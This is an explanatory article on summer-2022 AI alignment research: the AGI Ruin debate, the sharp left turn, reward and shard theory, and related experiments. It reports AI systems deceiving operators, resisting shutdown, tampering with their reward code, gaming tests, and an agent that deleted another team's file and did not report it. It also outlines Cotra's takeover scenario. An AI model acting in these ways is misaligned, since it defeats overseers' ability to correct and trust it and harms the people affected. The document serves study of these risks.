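# The AI Alignment Forum from July to September 2022

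## The Forum in the summer of 2022

The AI Alignment Forum is a website for research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Between July and September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, it published a number of posts whose ideas researchers still debate. Some are general arguments about how advanced AI will behave. Others start from observations of people or of the language model GPT-3, or report experiments on networks small enough to analyze in detail. Most relate to a dispute that began in June over how much anyone can learn about aligning a very powerful AI before one exists.

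### How the Forum works

The Forum's developers also run LessWrong, an older discussion site about better reasoning and decision-making, where AI is one subject among many. They opened a test version of the Forum in July 2018 and launched it that October as the successor to the Agent Foundations Forum, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that the site was meant to be a hub for technical research that was also accessible to newcomers.

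Anyone could read the AI Alignment Forum, but few people could post to it directly. Its *Welcome & FAQ!*, which the team updated in August 2021, put the membership at about 50 to 100 people, from organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff wrote several of the posts discussed here. A person could join only if several existing members were excited about their work. A job in the field was not enough, because every member could also promote other people's writing to the Forum and so acted as a kind of curator. Outsiders could publish on LessWrong and hope for promotion, or submit a post to a review queue, where they would get a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation if the post was rejected.

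Every Forum post also appeared automatically on LessWrong, where anyone with an account could comment. The two sites share a database but keep separate scores. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), an analysis of a small network, has 106 points on the Forum and 373 on LessWrong. According to a comment under the Forum's original 2018 FAQ, LessWrong users can vote on Forum content once a Forum member has promoted something they wrote.

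### Training, and the models of mid-2022

Developers build a language model in stages, and the posts assume some knowledge of them. In pretraining, developers collect a very large body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train a neural network to predict each token from those before it. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error on one prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The error is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average error, and repeats this over the whole collection. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Pretraining does not single out helpful text. A model that has only been pretrained may respond to an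 instruction with more instructions, because lists of instructions are common in the text it was trained on.

Reinforcement learning trains a system with scores, rather than with text to imitate. The system acts, a person or a program gives the result a numerical score called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.

OpenAI combined the two methods in InstructGPT, a family of models that it made the default in its paid service in January 2022. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The language model then produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning raised the probability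 of the high-scoring ones, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. But because the method rewards answers that raters approve of, it can reward wrong ones.

The models most people on the Forum could try were GPT-3 and its InstructGPT descendants. ChatGPT, a free chatbot with the same kind of training, came out on 30 November. People disagreed about what GPT-3 could do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had published its silly answers to absurd questions, and a reply in LessWrong's archive for 15 June showed that adding a short instruction got the same model to flag such questions as nonsense.

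Companies did not release their strongest systems. In MIRI's *July 2022 Newsletter*, Bensinger (2022) reported that Google's Minerva had scored 50.3% on MATH, a set of problems at the level of high-school competitions, where the previous best was 6.9%. The results on MATH and on a broad test of knowledge were above forecasters' 95th percentile, while progress on robustness was slower than they had predicted. After a spring of such announcements, the forecasting site Metaculus moved its date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, from 2057 to 2039. Bensinger put little weight on that date. Later models score so high on MATH that it is barely useful as a test, but in July 2022 a score of 50% was a shock, and it influenced what people wrote on the Forum.

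### "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's reply

On 5 June Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gave some forty numbered reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky would have accepted an AGI that carried out one enormous engineering task with a less than even chance of killing a billion people. He thought the problem was solvable in principle, and guessed that researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a safe superintelligence in six months. The difficulty, in his view, was that they had to do it soon and succeed at the first serious attempt.

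Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, so restraint by the leader would only delay the danger. He argued that somebody must therefore use a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and called this a "pivotal act". His example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He did not recommend this and offered it only to show how much power such an act would take, which was more than an AI weak enough to be harmless would have.

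Developers will therefore train their system in conditions where its mistakes are survivable, then rely on it in conditions where they are not. The outcome depends on generalization, which is how a trained system behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Yudkowsky expected abilities to carry over to new situations better than alignment does. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions. But many different goals lead to the same good behaviour during training, and nothing in the training data corrects a goal that differs from the intended one only in situations that have not yet come up.

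Yudkowsky also expected the usual safeguards to fail. Human raters make systematic errors, so a system that maximizes their approval will learn to exploit them. Tools for looking inside networks could not yet show whether a model was planning anything, and training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly favors bad thoughts that are harder to detect. A capable enough system can also behave well only while it is being watched.

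Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training on human feedback at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, replied on 19 June with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". Christiano agreed that powerful AI may well take control from humanity permanently, and that institutions may fail to respond even if experts come to agree on the danger. Christiano also accepted that the first critical attempt must succeed, but the main objection was that Yudkowsky conflated this with the claim that nothing before that attempt can teach researchers much about alignment. Christiano rejected that claim, arguing that researchers can produce alignment failures in weak systems, study them and test remedies, as engineers do in other fields.

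Christiano also doubted that the outcome would depend on a single decisive act. He expected weaker AIs to speed up research, including alignment research, long before any AI could overpower the world by itself, and he thought each could lower the risk a little. People could use this help because they can often judge work that they could not have produced. Yudkowsky compared AI training to natural selection, but Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison because breeders choose the traits they want and watch the results.

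Yudkowsky had already answered the point about experiments in his list. Some failures, especially deliberate deception, may appear only in systems capable enough to benefit from them, and a remedy that works on a weak system may fail on a more capable one. So the two agreed that experiments on weak systems are possible but disagreed about how much the results would show about stronger ones. In June 2022 nobody had a system of the kind either was describing, so neither could settle the matter by pointing to one. Researchers can act on Christiano's position, which is a practical advantage, and they did so in a good part of the summer's work.

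### The posts and their dates

Two MIRI posts discussed Yudkowsky's asymmetry. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicted a "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI's abilities extend far beyond its training while its alignment does not. In a sequel, Soares reviewed other researchers' plans and found that most did not address the sharp left turn. MIRI (2022) grouped both posts with "AGI Ruin" in one series.

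Other posts questioned assumptions about the AI itself. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) denied that reinforcement learning by default produces an agent whose goal is reward. *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous janus, described GPT as a system that simulates characters and has no fixed goals of its own. Quintin Pope and Turner attributed human values to "shards", influences on decisions that are formed by past reinforcement and active only in certain contexts.

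The experimental work came from researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks. Nanda and Lieberum worked out the algorithm behind grokking, in which a network suddenly succeeds on unseen examples long after it has memorized its training examples. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed how a network can store more features of its input than it has dimensions.

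Three more posts were widely read. Ajeya Cotra argued in July that training on human feedback, without specific countermeasures, would probably lead to an AI takeover. "chinchilla's wild implications", by the blogger nostalgebraist, concluded from DeepMind's scaling results that the supply of text now limited language models more than their size did. In August, Victoria Krakovna published the DeepMind alignment team's opinions on each of the arguments in "AGI Ruin".

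Soares's post, which began this sequence, went up on LessWrong on 15 June 2022, four days before Christiano's reply. Later accounts often misdate it. The EA Crux Project's *Sharp Left Turn* page, for instance, places it in July, possibly because MIRI republished the post on its own site on 4 July. LessWrong's archive dates the sequel to 12 July.

| Date in 2022 | Author | Post | Place in LessWrong's vote on 2022 |
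|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Yudkowsky | "AGI Ruin" | 1st |
| 15 June | Soares | The sharp left turn | 43rd |
| 19 June | Christiano | "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" | 3rd |
| 12 July | Soares | "On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge" | 14th |
| 18 July | Cotra | "Without specific countermeasures…" | 10th |
| 25 July | Turner | *Reward is not the optimization target* | 5th |
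| 31 July | nostalgebraist | "chinchilla's wild implications" | 24th |
| 12 August | Krakovna | "DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments" | 116th |
| 15 August | Nanda and Lieberum | The analysis of grokking | 31st |
| 2 September | janus | "Simulators" | 15th |
| 4 September | Pope and Turner | "The shard theory of human values" | 49th |
| 21 September (paper: 14 September) | Elhage and colleagues | *Toy Models of Superposition* | 73rd |

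### Votes and links

The places in the table come from LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, which numbers posts from zero, so Turner's fifth-place post is listed there as number 4. LessWrong waits a year before holding this vote, to find out which posts have lasting value. Of 5,330 posts from 2022, 168 got through the rounds of nomination and review, and even 73rd place is in the top 2% of the year's posts. Voters marked posts as good (1 point), important (4) or extremely important (9), within a budget of 500 points, and could also vote against a post.

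Because the vote comes later, its results can differ from LessWrong's ordinary score, which readers mostly build up in the weeks after publication. The DeepMind opinions had 395 points on that score and Turner's post had 375, but Turner's post ranked more than a hundred places higher in the vote. A survey of opinions on a current argument attracts many readers, but voters seem to have found Turner's claim about how training works more useful in the long run.

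Readers can't tell from either figure who was right. Yudkowsky and Christiano contradict each other on the central question, yet the same voters ranked both in the top three. The voters were also LessWrong's general readers, who ranked essays on sleep, lithium and bamboo in the same ballot, so the result doesn't represent the views of the Forum's 50 to 100 members, let alone those of machine-learning researchers at large.

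The posts rank differently by links from other posts than they did in the vote. By December 2023, "Simulators" had 127 links, Soares's sharp left turn post had 96, and Turner's post had 62, though Turner's had finished 38 places above Soares's in the vote. Later authors linked to a post when they needed its idea, even if only to argue against it, and "sharp left turn" quickly became the standard name for an idea that many people wanted to dispute.

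Both measures probably undercount the experimental work. Anthropic, an AI company, published the superposition paper on a site for its interpretability research, and the Forum carried only a link and a summary a week later. That link has 69 points on LessWrong, compared with 719 for "Simulators", but the score does not reflect readers who went straight to the paper. Nanda wrote in a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* that a large part of its impact was drawing people into the field, and that this was hard to measure.

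## Arguments from evolution and from the learning rule

Soares and Turner both asked how what a training process selects for relates to what the trained system ends up wanting. Soares argued mainly by comparing AI training with human evolution, and Turner by looking at how reinforcement learning changes a network, but neither ran experiments.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares compared solving alignment to mastering any other scientific field, and did not consider it extraordinarily hard as a technical problem. He was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on the hard part. He expected that some team would eventually train an AI whose skills carry over to physics, bioengineering and psychology without much practice in them, just as humans reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering.

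In Soares's explanation, many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, just as arithmetic underlies every fact about adding up apples. Training on almost anything therefore pulls a system toward general competence, which he described as sliding into an "attractor well". But a competent system can use its competence to pursue almost any goal. The goal is a "free parameter", and no comparably strong force pulls it toward the one its developers intended.

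Greater competence can also undo restraints that developers have trained into a system. For example, developers might train a system to let people switch it off. Once the system can plan well, it can work out that being switched off would make it achieve less of almost any goal, which gives it a reason to resist. Soares expected this reasoning to override the training unless researchers solved the underlying problem first.

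He illustrated this with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs pursue goals that the operators describe in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in *Minecraft* and answer moral dilemmas correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system makes the sharp left turn. It still avoids convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, as it was trained to, because accurate beliefs help with any goal. But its training to accept shutdown stops working, and it starts to deceive its operators when that is useful.

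Soares's main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives. Apes could not reason about genes, so selection gave them hunger and a liking for sex instead. Humans can reason about genes, but they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

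He said in advance that a language model handling moral questions as well as other questions would not reassure him, because he expected systems to improve on such measures before the turn. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a turn, though he could not say which levels. He admitted that most of the early warning he expected had already arrived, so people who were still sceptical would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. This makes his prediction very hard to test early enough for the result to be useful.

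In July, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022) applied the argument to other people's research through imaginary conversations with them. One plan was to train a second network to report what an AI knows. Soares replied that the AI's largest gains might come from outside the training procedure, as humanity's came from culture and textbooks rather than genes, and that the second network might then be unable to read the AI's new concepts. Another plan was to train AI to be truthful. He answered that nobody knew how to keep a very capable system directed at any goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, and that truth is a harder concept than diamond. He was more favorable to John Wentworth's search for concepts that any mind would find useful, because it might let people locate a goal inside an alien mind.

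Some of the researchers objected. One, who wrote most of the alignment appendix to the paper on truthful AI, said that it had never offered truthfulness as a way around the central problems. Christiano said he would take the sharp left turn more seriously as a bottleneck if it summed up a pattern in the failures of many specific plans, but he did not yet see one.

### Objections to the analogy

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out in a comment on Soares's first post that AI training resembles evolution in some ways but not others, and that any solution to alignment will rely on one of the differences. The analogy therefore cannot rule out a plan until someone examines the differences. Ngo also asked why an AI would not become very good at science well before it began to pursue goals single-mindedly. Even if the two abilities have the same basis, one could develop before the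 other. Matter and energy, for example, are the same thing at a deep level, but people can control huge amounts of energy and still cannot make human-sized piles of matter. If Ngo is right about the order, very capable AI could help people with alignment for a time before it has much reason to resist them. In July he gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%.

Quintin Pope argued that August that training an AI is more like a human learning over a lifetime than like evolution. Evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by shaping the brain's learning process and reward circuitry, and each person's values then grew out of those and the person's experiences. Learning over a lifetime is much more reliable. People born blind, for instance, still end up with recognizably human values, though their experience is very different. Developers also choose the training data and the rewards.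 A commenter on Soares's July post added that human behaviour has generalized fairly well when compared with ancestral behaviour instead of genetic fitness, since people still tell stories, make friends and enjoy food.

This is a strong objection to the condom example, but it does not address Soares's point about gains from outside training. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind split his prediction into three claims, which made it easier to see which parts each objection affects. The first is that an AI's capabilities will generalize to many domains. The second is that alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition. The third is that humans will be unable to intervene, either because they do not notice in time or because they cannot fix the problem fast enough. The DeepMind version does not require the capabilities to arrive together or in a sudden jump, so a slow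 transition could be just as dangerous if the other claims hold. Pope's argument applies mostly to the second claim, and Ngo's question about timing to the third.

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, accepted Pope's complaint about evolution and offered a different analogy, in which a demigod called Ev designs the human brain 100,000 years ago, including its learning process and innate drives, tests it in Africa and then leaves. When Ev returns today, she finds people taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them and exploring imaginary worlds on a screen. Her design worked well in the test environment, but humans kept inventing things, which gave them options she had never tested.

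Byrnes defined the sharp left turn as the change to AI that can produce ideas, judge which ones make sense and keep building on the good ones, in any field and without human help. He thought that the AI available in January 2025 could not do this to any significant degree, and noted that it had not proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. AI systems have since proved several. But a computer can check a formal proof, and Byrnes was more interested in fields where no such check exists, such as philosophy or business strategy.

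He weighed this against the opposite thesis, from Pope and Beren Millidge, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. People generally find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone who has no idea how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one, so an AI that has learned human preferences could apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes thought this worked as long as people supervise the AI closely and can say what they think of each new option. He doubted it would work for an AI that goes on learning and changing its concepts on its own, and was mostly pessimistic. The two theses are largely about different kinds of AI, so evidence from closely supervised systems does little to show which is right for autonomous ones.

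A recent outside review illustrates the difficulty. METR, an organization that evaluates AI for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight.

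If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, the absence of a catastrophe so far is little evidence against Soares, who predicted trouble only once capabilities went much further. It isn't evidence for him either, since his critics also expected no catastrophe by now. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". The safety margin may also be shrinking. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

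### What reward does to a network

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* addresses a narrower question. It denies that reinforcement learning produces "reward optimizers" by default. Turner used this term for agents that get a lot of reward and also reliably prefer getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A robot of this kind would rather have its reward button pressed than put the trash away. Many people described reinforcement learning as if it produced such agents, and so did standard textbooks.

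The claim is easiest to understand from the formula. An agent's policy gives each possible action a probability, which depends on the network's weights, written θ. After the agent takes an action *a*, a simple policy-gradient method changes the weights like this:

new θ = old θ + α × *G* × ∇ log π(*a*)

Here π(*a*) is the probability the policy gave to the action, and ∇ log π(*a*) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The learning rate α scales the size of each step. *G* is the return, the sum of the rewards from that action on, usually with later rewards counting for less.

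Suppose a robot has a single weight, θ, and two possible actions, putting trash in the can or wandering off. It puts the trash in the can with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so when θ = 0, each action has a probability of 0.5. The robot puts the trash in the can. The gradient of log *p* is then 1 − *p*, or 0.5. If α is 1 and the only reward is immediate, the result depends on the reward as follows.

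| Reward | Change in θ | New probability of using the can |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The reward only scales the change and, when negative, reverses it. The robot does not have to observe the reward or have any concept of it, and the formula does not insert a desire for reward into the network. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into an agent.

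In his main example, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in the can. At first, the robot acts on cues such as seeing trash nearby, so training strengthens those habits. Later it learns how the button works. If it pressed the button, it would learn to press it more and put away less trash. A robot that has come to care about trash therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as many people avoid addictive drugs because they foresee how the drugs would change them. Pope added in a footnote that the robot might still want control of the button to stop people from changing its values, so it could be dangerous without caring about reward.

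Turner argued that training can select for agents that get high reward without producing agents that want reward. He cited the same fact that Soares had used, that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue it. Pope's criticism of the analogy weakens Turner's argument less than Soares's, because Turner needed only one counterexample to show that selecting for something doesn't guarantee agents that want it. Turner also pointed out that training selects equally for whatever goes along with reward. For example, if an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking reward.

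That reply shows that reward-seeking is not inevitable, but it doesn't show that it is unlikely. If the robot had put the trash away because it expected a reward, the update would have raised the probability of that action by the same amount. On a related point, Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to an action. In November 2022 he corrected his post to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, because the original claim is not true of policy-gradient methods in general.

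In September 2023 he added that the post is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Other systems learn to predict the reward of different plans and then search for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Those systems do search for a form of reward, and the simple formula above does not describe how they choose.

### Cotra's case for playing the training game

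A week before Turner's post, Ajeya Cotra had argued for a more worrying outcome. In her scenario, a company trains a single model, Alex, on a wide range of computer work and has people score the results. Alex becomes capable enough to understand its raters and its training. Because raters make mistakes, honest behaviour scores a little worse than working out what will get a high score and doing it, which Cotra called playing the training game. If the company catches and penalizes a deception, Alex may learn either to be honest or to deceive only when nobody will notice.

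Alex behaves well while people can check its work. Once many copies of it are doing research that humans can't follow, it may do better by taking control of its own rewards than by continuing to please people. Cotra's argument does not require reward to be Alex's final goal. An Alex that wanted something else would still have a reason to score well during training, because training might otherwise change what it wants.

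So Turner's argument, if right, rules out only one version of Cotra's scenario. His trash robot also differs importantly from Alex, Cotra's model, because it picks up its habits before it learns what the button does, whereas Alex understands its training while training is still shaping it.

### Cheating and its motives

Turner later conceded much of this point. He had assumed that a drive for reward would have to form early in reinforcement learning, when an agent knows nothing about reward. But language models learn about reward from text during pretraining, so thoughts about reward may be present when reinforcement learning starts, and training can strengthen them. He withdrew the argument and now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a model may have read that smart AIs always chase reward, and may act accordingly.

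He argued that the cheating people saw in models in 2025 did not refute his post, because people use "reward hacking" to mean two different things. In specification gaming, a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, for example by hardcoding the answers to a program's tests. In reward optimization, it pursues the score for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that computes it. He said his post was about reward optimization, while nearly everything researchers had observed was specification gaming. The boundary isn't always clear. One reader brought up a model that was told to make a program run faster and changed the timer to show zero. Another thought this was still specification gaming, because the timer supplies information to the scoring function but is not part of it.

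As evidence, Turner cited *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic. Its researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, from flattering users about their politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. Then they gave it access to the code for its own reward. Turner wrote that it altered the code 8 times in about 33,000 trials, but Anthropic counted 45 times in 32,768, or roughly 0.14%. Tampering was rare, but a model without the training on gameable tasks never did it in 100,000 trials, so practice at small cheats did sometimes lead to tampering. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an Anthropic study of August 2026 similarly found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

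Turner also set out what would prove him wrong. He predicted that nobody would publish a case of ordinary reinforcement learning producing a system that, across varied tasks, chooses reward without the task more than 70% of the time and also tries to influence the reward signal. Systems instructed to maximize reward, or trained on examples of doing so, would not count. A stricter version requires evidence that the behaviour does not come from stories about AI in the pretraining text. The test is clear but demanding, because a model that cared only about its score would not meet the conditions if it got that score by doing its tasks without tampering.

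Current models differ widely in how much they cheat, so cheating is evidently not an unavoidable result of training a capable model. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, as InternetUA and Gray Swan report.

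These rates do not show why a model cheats. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. An agent that cared only about freeing space would do this, and so would one that cared about its score. Similarly, a model that rarely cheats may have no wish to cheat, or it may expect to be caught.

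Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the problem to other motives that training could favour. A model might want reward for the whole task, or only a high return on its current action. If it receives a single undiscounted reward at the end, the two are equal at every step, so the model behaves the same either way. It might instead want developers to deploy it, and would then give up reward whenever doing so made deployment more likely.

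One way to tell these apart is to give a model real control over its own training inside an isolated computer, and to tell it so. A model that seeks only immediate reward should set its reward to the maximum, while one that seeks deployment should hold back, because developers would not deploy a model that did that. The test depends on the model believing that it has this control. Redwood Research warns that if developers train models on the results, a reward-seeker may learn not to believe it.

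## Theories drawn from watching people and GPT

Shard theory and "Simulators" generalize from the behaviour of existing minds, humans and GPT-3 respectively, whereas Soares and Turner reasoned from a training process to the mind it would produce. Both theories hold that behaviour depends heavily on the situation and that it is a mistake to look for one fixed goal behind it.

### From a reward to a value

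Quintin Pope and Alex Turner made three assumptions about the brain in "The shard theory of human values". The first is that most of its circuits start out roughly random in their fine detail, so their content is learned rather than directly set by genes. The second is that the brain constantly learns to predict what it will sense next, much as GPT learns to predict text, and so builds a model of the world. The third is that it also does reinforcement learning, with rewards from simple circuits specified by genes, such as one that responds to sugar.

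In Pope and Turner's main example, a baby happens to drink some juice. The sugar sets off a reward, which strengthens whatever the baby was thinking and doing just before, such as reaching for the pouch. At first the baby gains little more than a reflex that works when a pouch is in front of it. Another day the pouch is behind the baby, and the reward strengthens turning round as well. Meanwhile, predictive learning has given the baby a concept of juice and some idea of what its own movements lead to. Rewards can then strengthen crude planning, in which the baby makes a movement because it expects the movement to bring juice into view. Similar rewards eventually produce what Pope and Turner call a shard, a bundle of influences on the baby's decisions that becomes active when juice is a possibility.

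The child acts to get juice and may know nothing about the circuit that responds to sugar. Like Turner's trash robot, a child who can think ahead also has a reason to avoid anything that would change this value, such as a plan that would make them dislike juice.

Usually several shards are active at once, and Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for and against plans. A juice shard might favour opening the fridge while another, built by a parent's approval, counts against it. The child's action depends on which shards the situation activates and how strong they are. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, gives a social example in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). Seeing a friend smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke.

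Pope and Turner used the theory to explain several human habits. Most people would wade into a pond to save a drowning child but do little for a child in equal danger far away. On their account, people develop concern for others through rewards that come mostly from helping someone in front of them, so a distant child activates that concern only weakly. The same idea explains why people cannot write down all their values, since any list leaves out those that are inactive at the time.

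These explanations cover habits that were already known, and other theories can explain the same habits. When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, a proponent replied that the best way to refute the theory was to disprove one of its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain does not do reinforcement learning. Direct experiments on people are difficult because a person's shards depend on their whole history of rewards.

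### The plan for diamonds

David Udell's August 2022 overview, *Shard Theory*, explains why alignment researchers were interested in how a baby comes to value juice. Humans were the only existing reinforcement learners with general intelligence, so researchers could observe only in humans what values such a learner acquires. If crude rewards for sugar and smiles can lead people to care about their friends, developers might be able to instill good values in an AI without defining them exactly. Partial success would also help, because an AI with many shards would still give people some weight if one of those shards were concerned with them.

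Turner worked through a simple case in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. The problem, which MIRI had long used as a test case, is to build an AI that makes as much diamond as possible. MIRI chose diamond because it is much easier to define than human welfare. Turner's AI first learns by prediction and by imitating people. It then does a series of tasks, from walking up to a diamond to winning chess games and solving hard mazes, and each success brings it near a diamond and earns a reward. Turner hoped this training would build a strong diamond shard among others, and that the AI would keep that shard once it could foresee changes to its own values. In December 2022 he added that he was not trying to produce a pure diamond maximizer, which he considered extremely hard and unnatural.

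Soares replied that October in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He thought training focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers toward them. If developers add tasks that require real thinking, the rewards will also promote other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Any concern for diamonds that forms may attach to glittering things, or to being near diamonds. Soares also worried about what happens when the AI reflects on its conflicting shards. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people or less about nearby ones, and the strength of the two feelings beforehand does not determine which they choose.

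Turner answered that his tasks did require thinking, and asked why the AI would care about glittering things instead of diamonds when it could care about both. He argued that if the diamond shard is strong when the AI starts to reflect, it will count against any resolution that leads to fewer diamonds. He agreed that the shard might not form properly and that Soares's worry about reflection was plausible.

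Turner's reply depends on that "if". A reader in the same discussion suggested that shards for doing science or gaining power would have an advantage because they are closest to the planning process that carries out the reflection, while a liking for diamonds might be more like an urge to eat ice cream. Another reader proposed training a million such AIs with different rewards and studying which ones came to value diamonds, but acknowledged that the AIs that looked best might only be better liars.

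### Genes and conscious plans

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller attacked the theory's first assumption in October 2022 as a version of the blank slate, the idea that nearly everything in the mind comes from experience. He argued from heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. In a 2015 review of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, average heritability was 49%, and growing up in the same family typically had a negligible effect. The heritability of political values is about 40%. Miller added that if genes only set up a few reward circuits before birth, heritability should fall as experience accumulates. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

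Pope was surprised by this reading, and roughly guessed that genes explain half the variation in a typical trait, including values. Shard theory was a claim about how genes have this influence. Genes can't specify which neurons will represent death, because those differ from person to person, so they have to work through things like the reward circuits. Steven Byrnes, whose writing on the brain had influenced the theory, also found the rise with age unsurprising. A child with an innate leaning toward authoritarian ideas may never have encountered one, but by adulthood that person has encountered many ideas and kept those that suited them.

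These replies answer most of Miller's evidence, because heritability figures do not show how genes produce their effect. But if the theory is compatible with almost any level of heritability, these figures cannot support it either.

*Shard theory*, a review by Rishika Bose from June 2024, compared the theory with the psychology of learning. Bose found a good match with conditioning, the kind of learning that made Pavlov's dogs salivate at a metronome. In one experiment, people got faster at finding circles in colours that had earlier earned them money, and the effect was stronger in those who released more dopamine. She thought the theory neglected top-down influences. For example, someone on a diet can reach for juice, remember the diet and take water instead. People also get most of the concepts behind their long-term plans from others, not from their own rewards. She also doubted that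 brain structure matters as little as the theory implies, since a dog with a human's experiences would still have a dog's values.

Bose wrote the review as a four-week course project, so it surveys known psychology and does not include a new test. The point about planning is weaker than it looks, because Pope and Turner did include planning and a learned model of the world. They did not explain when a plan overrides an urge, which is also what Turner and Soares were arguing about.

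### A mouse in a maze

Turner's group tested the idea of context-dependent goals on a network that moves a mouse through a maze toward cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) collected about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the two. They tried to predict its choice from the distance between the cheese and the corner, the path distance from the decision point to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing cheese. The straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for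 path length, although the network sees the whole maze at once.

The group then looked inside the network. At one layer, 11 of the 128 channels, which are grids of activations, appeared to track where the cheese was. The group replaced these channels' activations with values from a different maze. This changed the most likely move at the point of decision in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse toward the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese was more effective at directing the mouse, so the network must also track cheese in ways the group had not found.

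Turner thought the group had looked for shards and found them, and said he would not have tried the project without the theory. One reader admired the work but could not see what it had to do with shard theory. The results count against describing this network as pursuing a single goal. But many theories would predict a mixture of the two goals, because the network's training never separated the cheese from the corner. The theory's central claim is that rewards build shards, and the group did not observe this happening because it studied a finished network.

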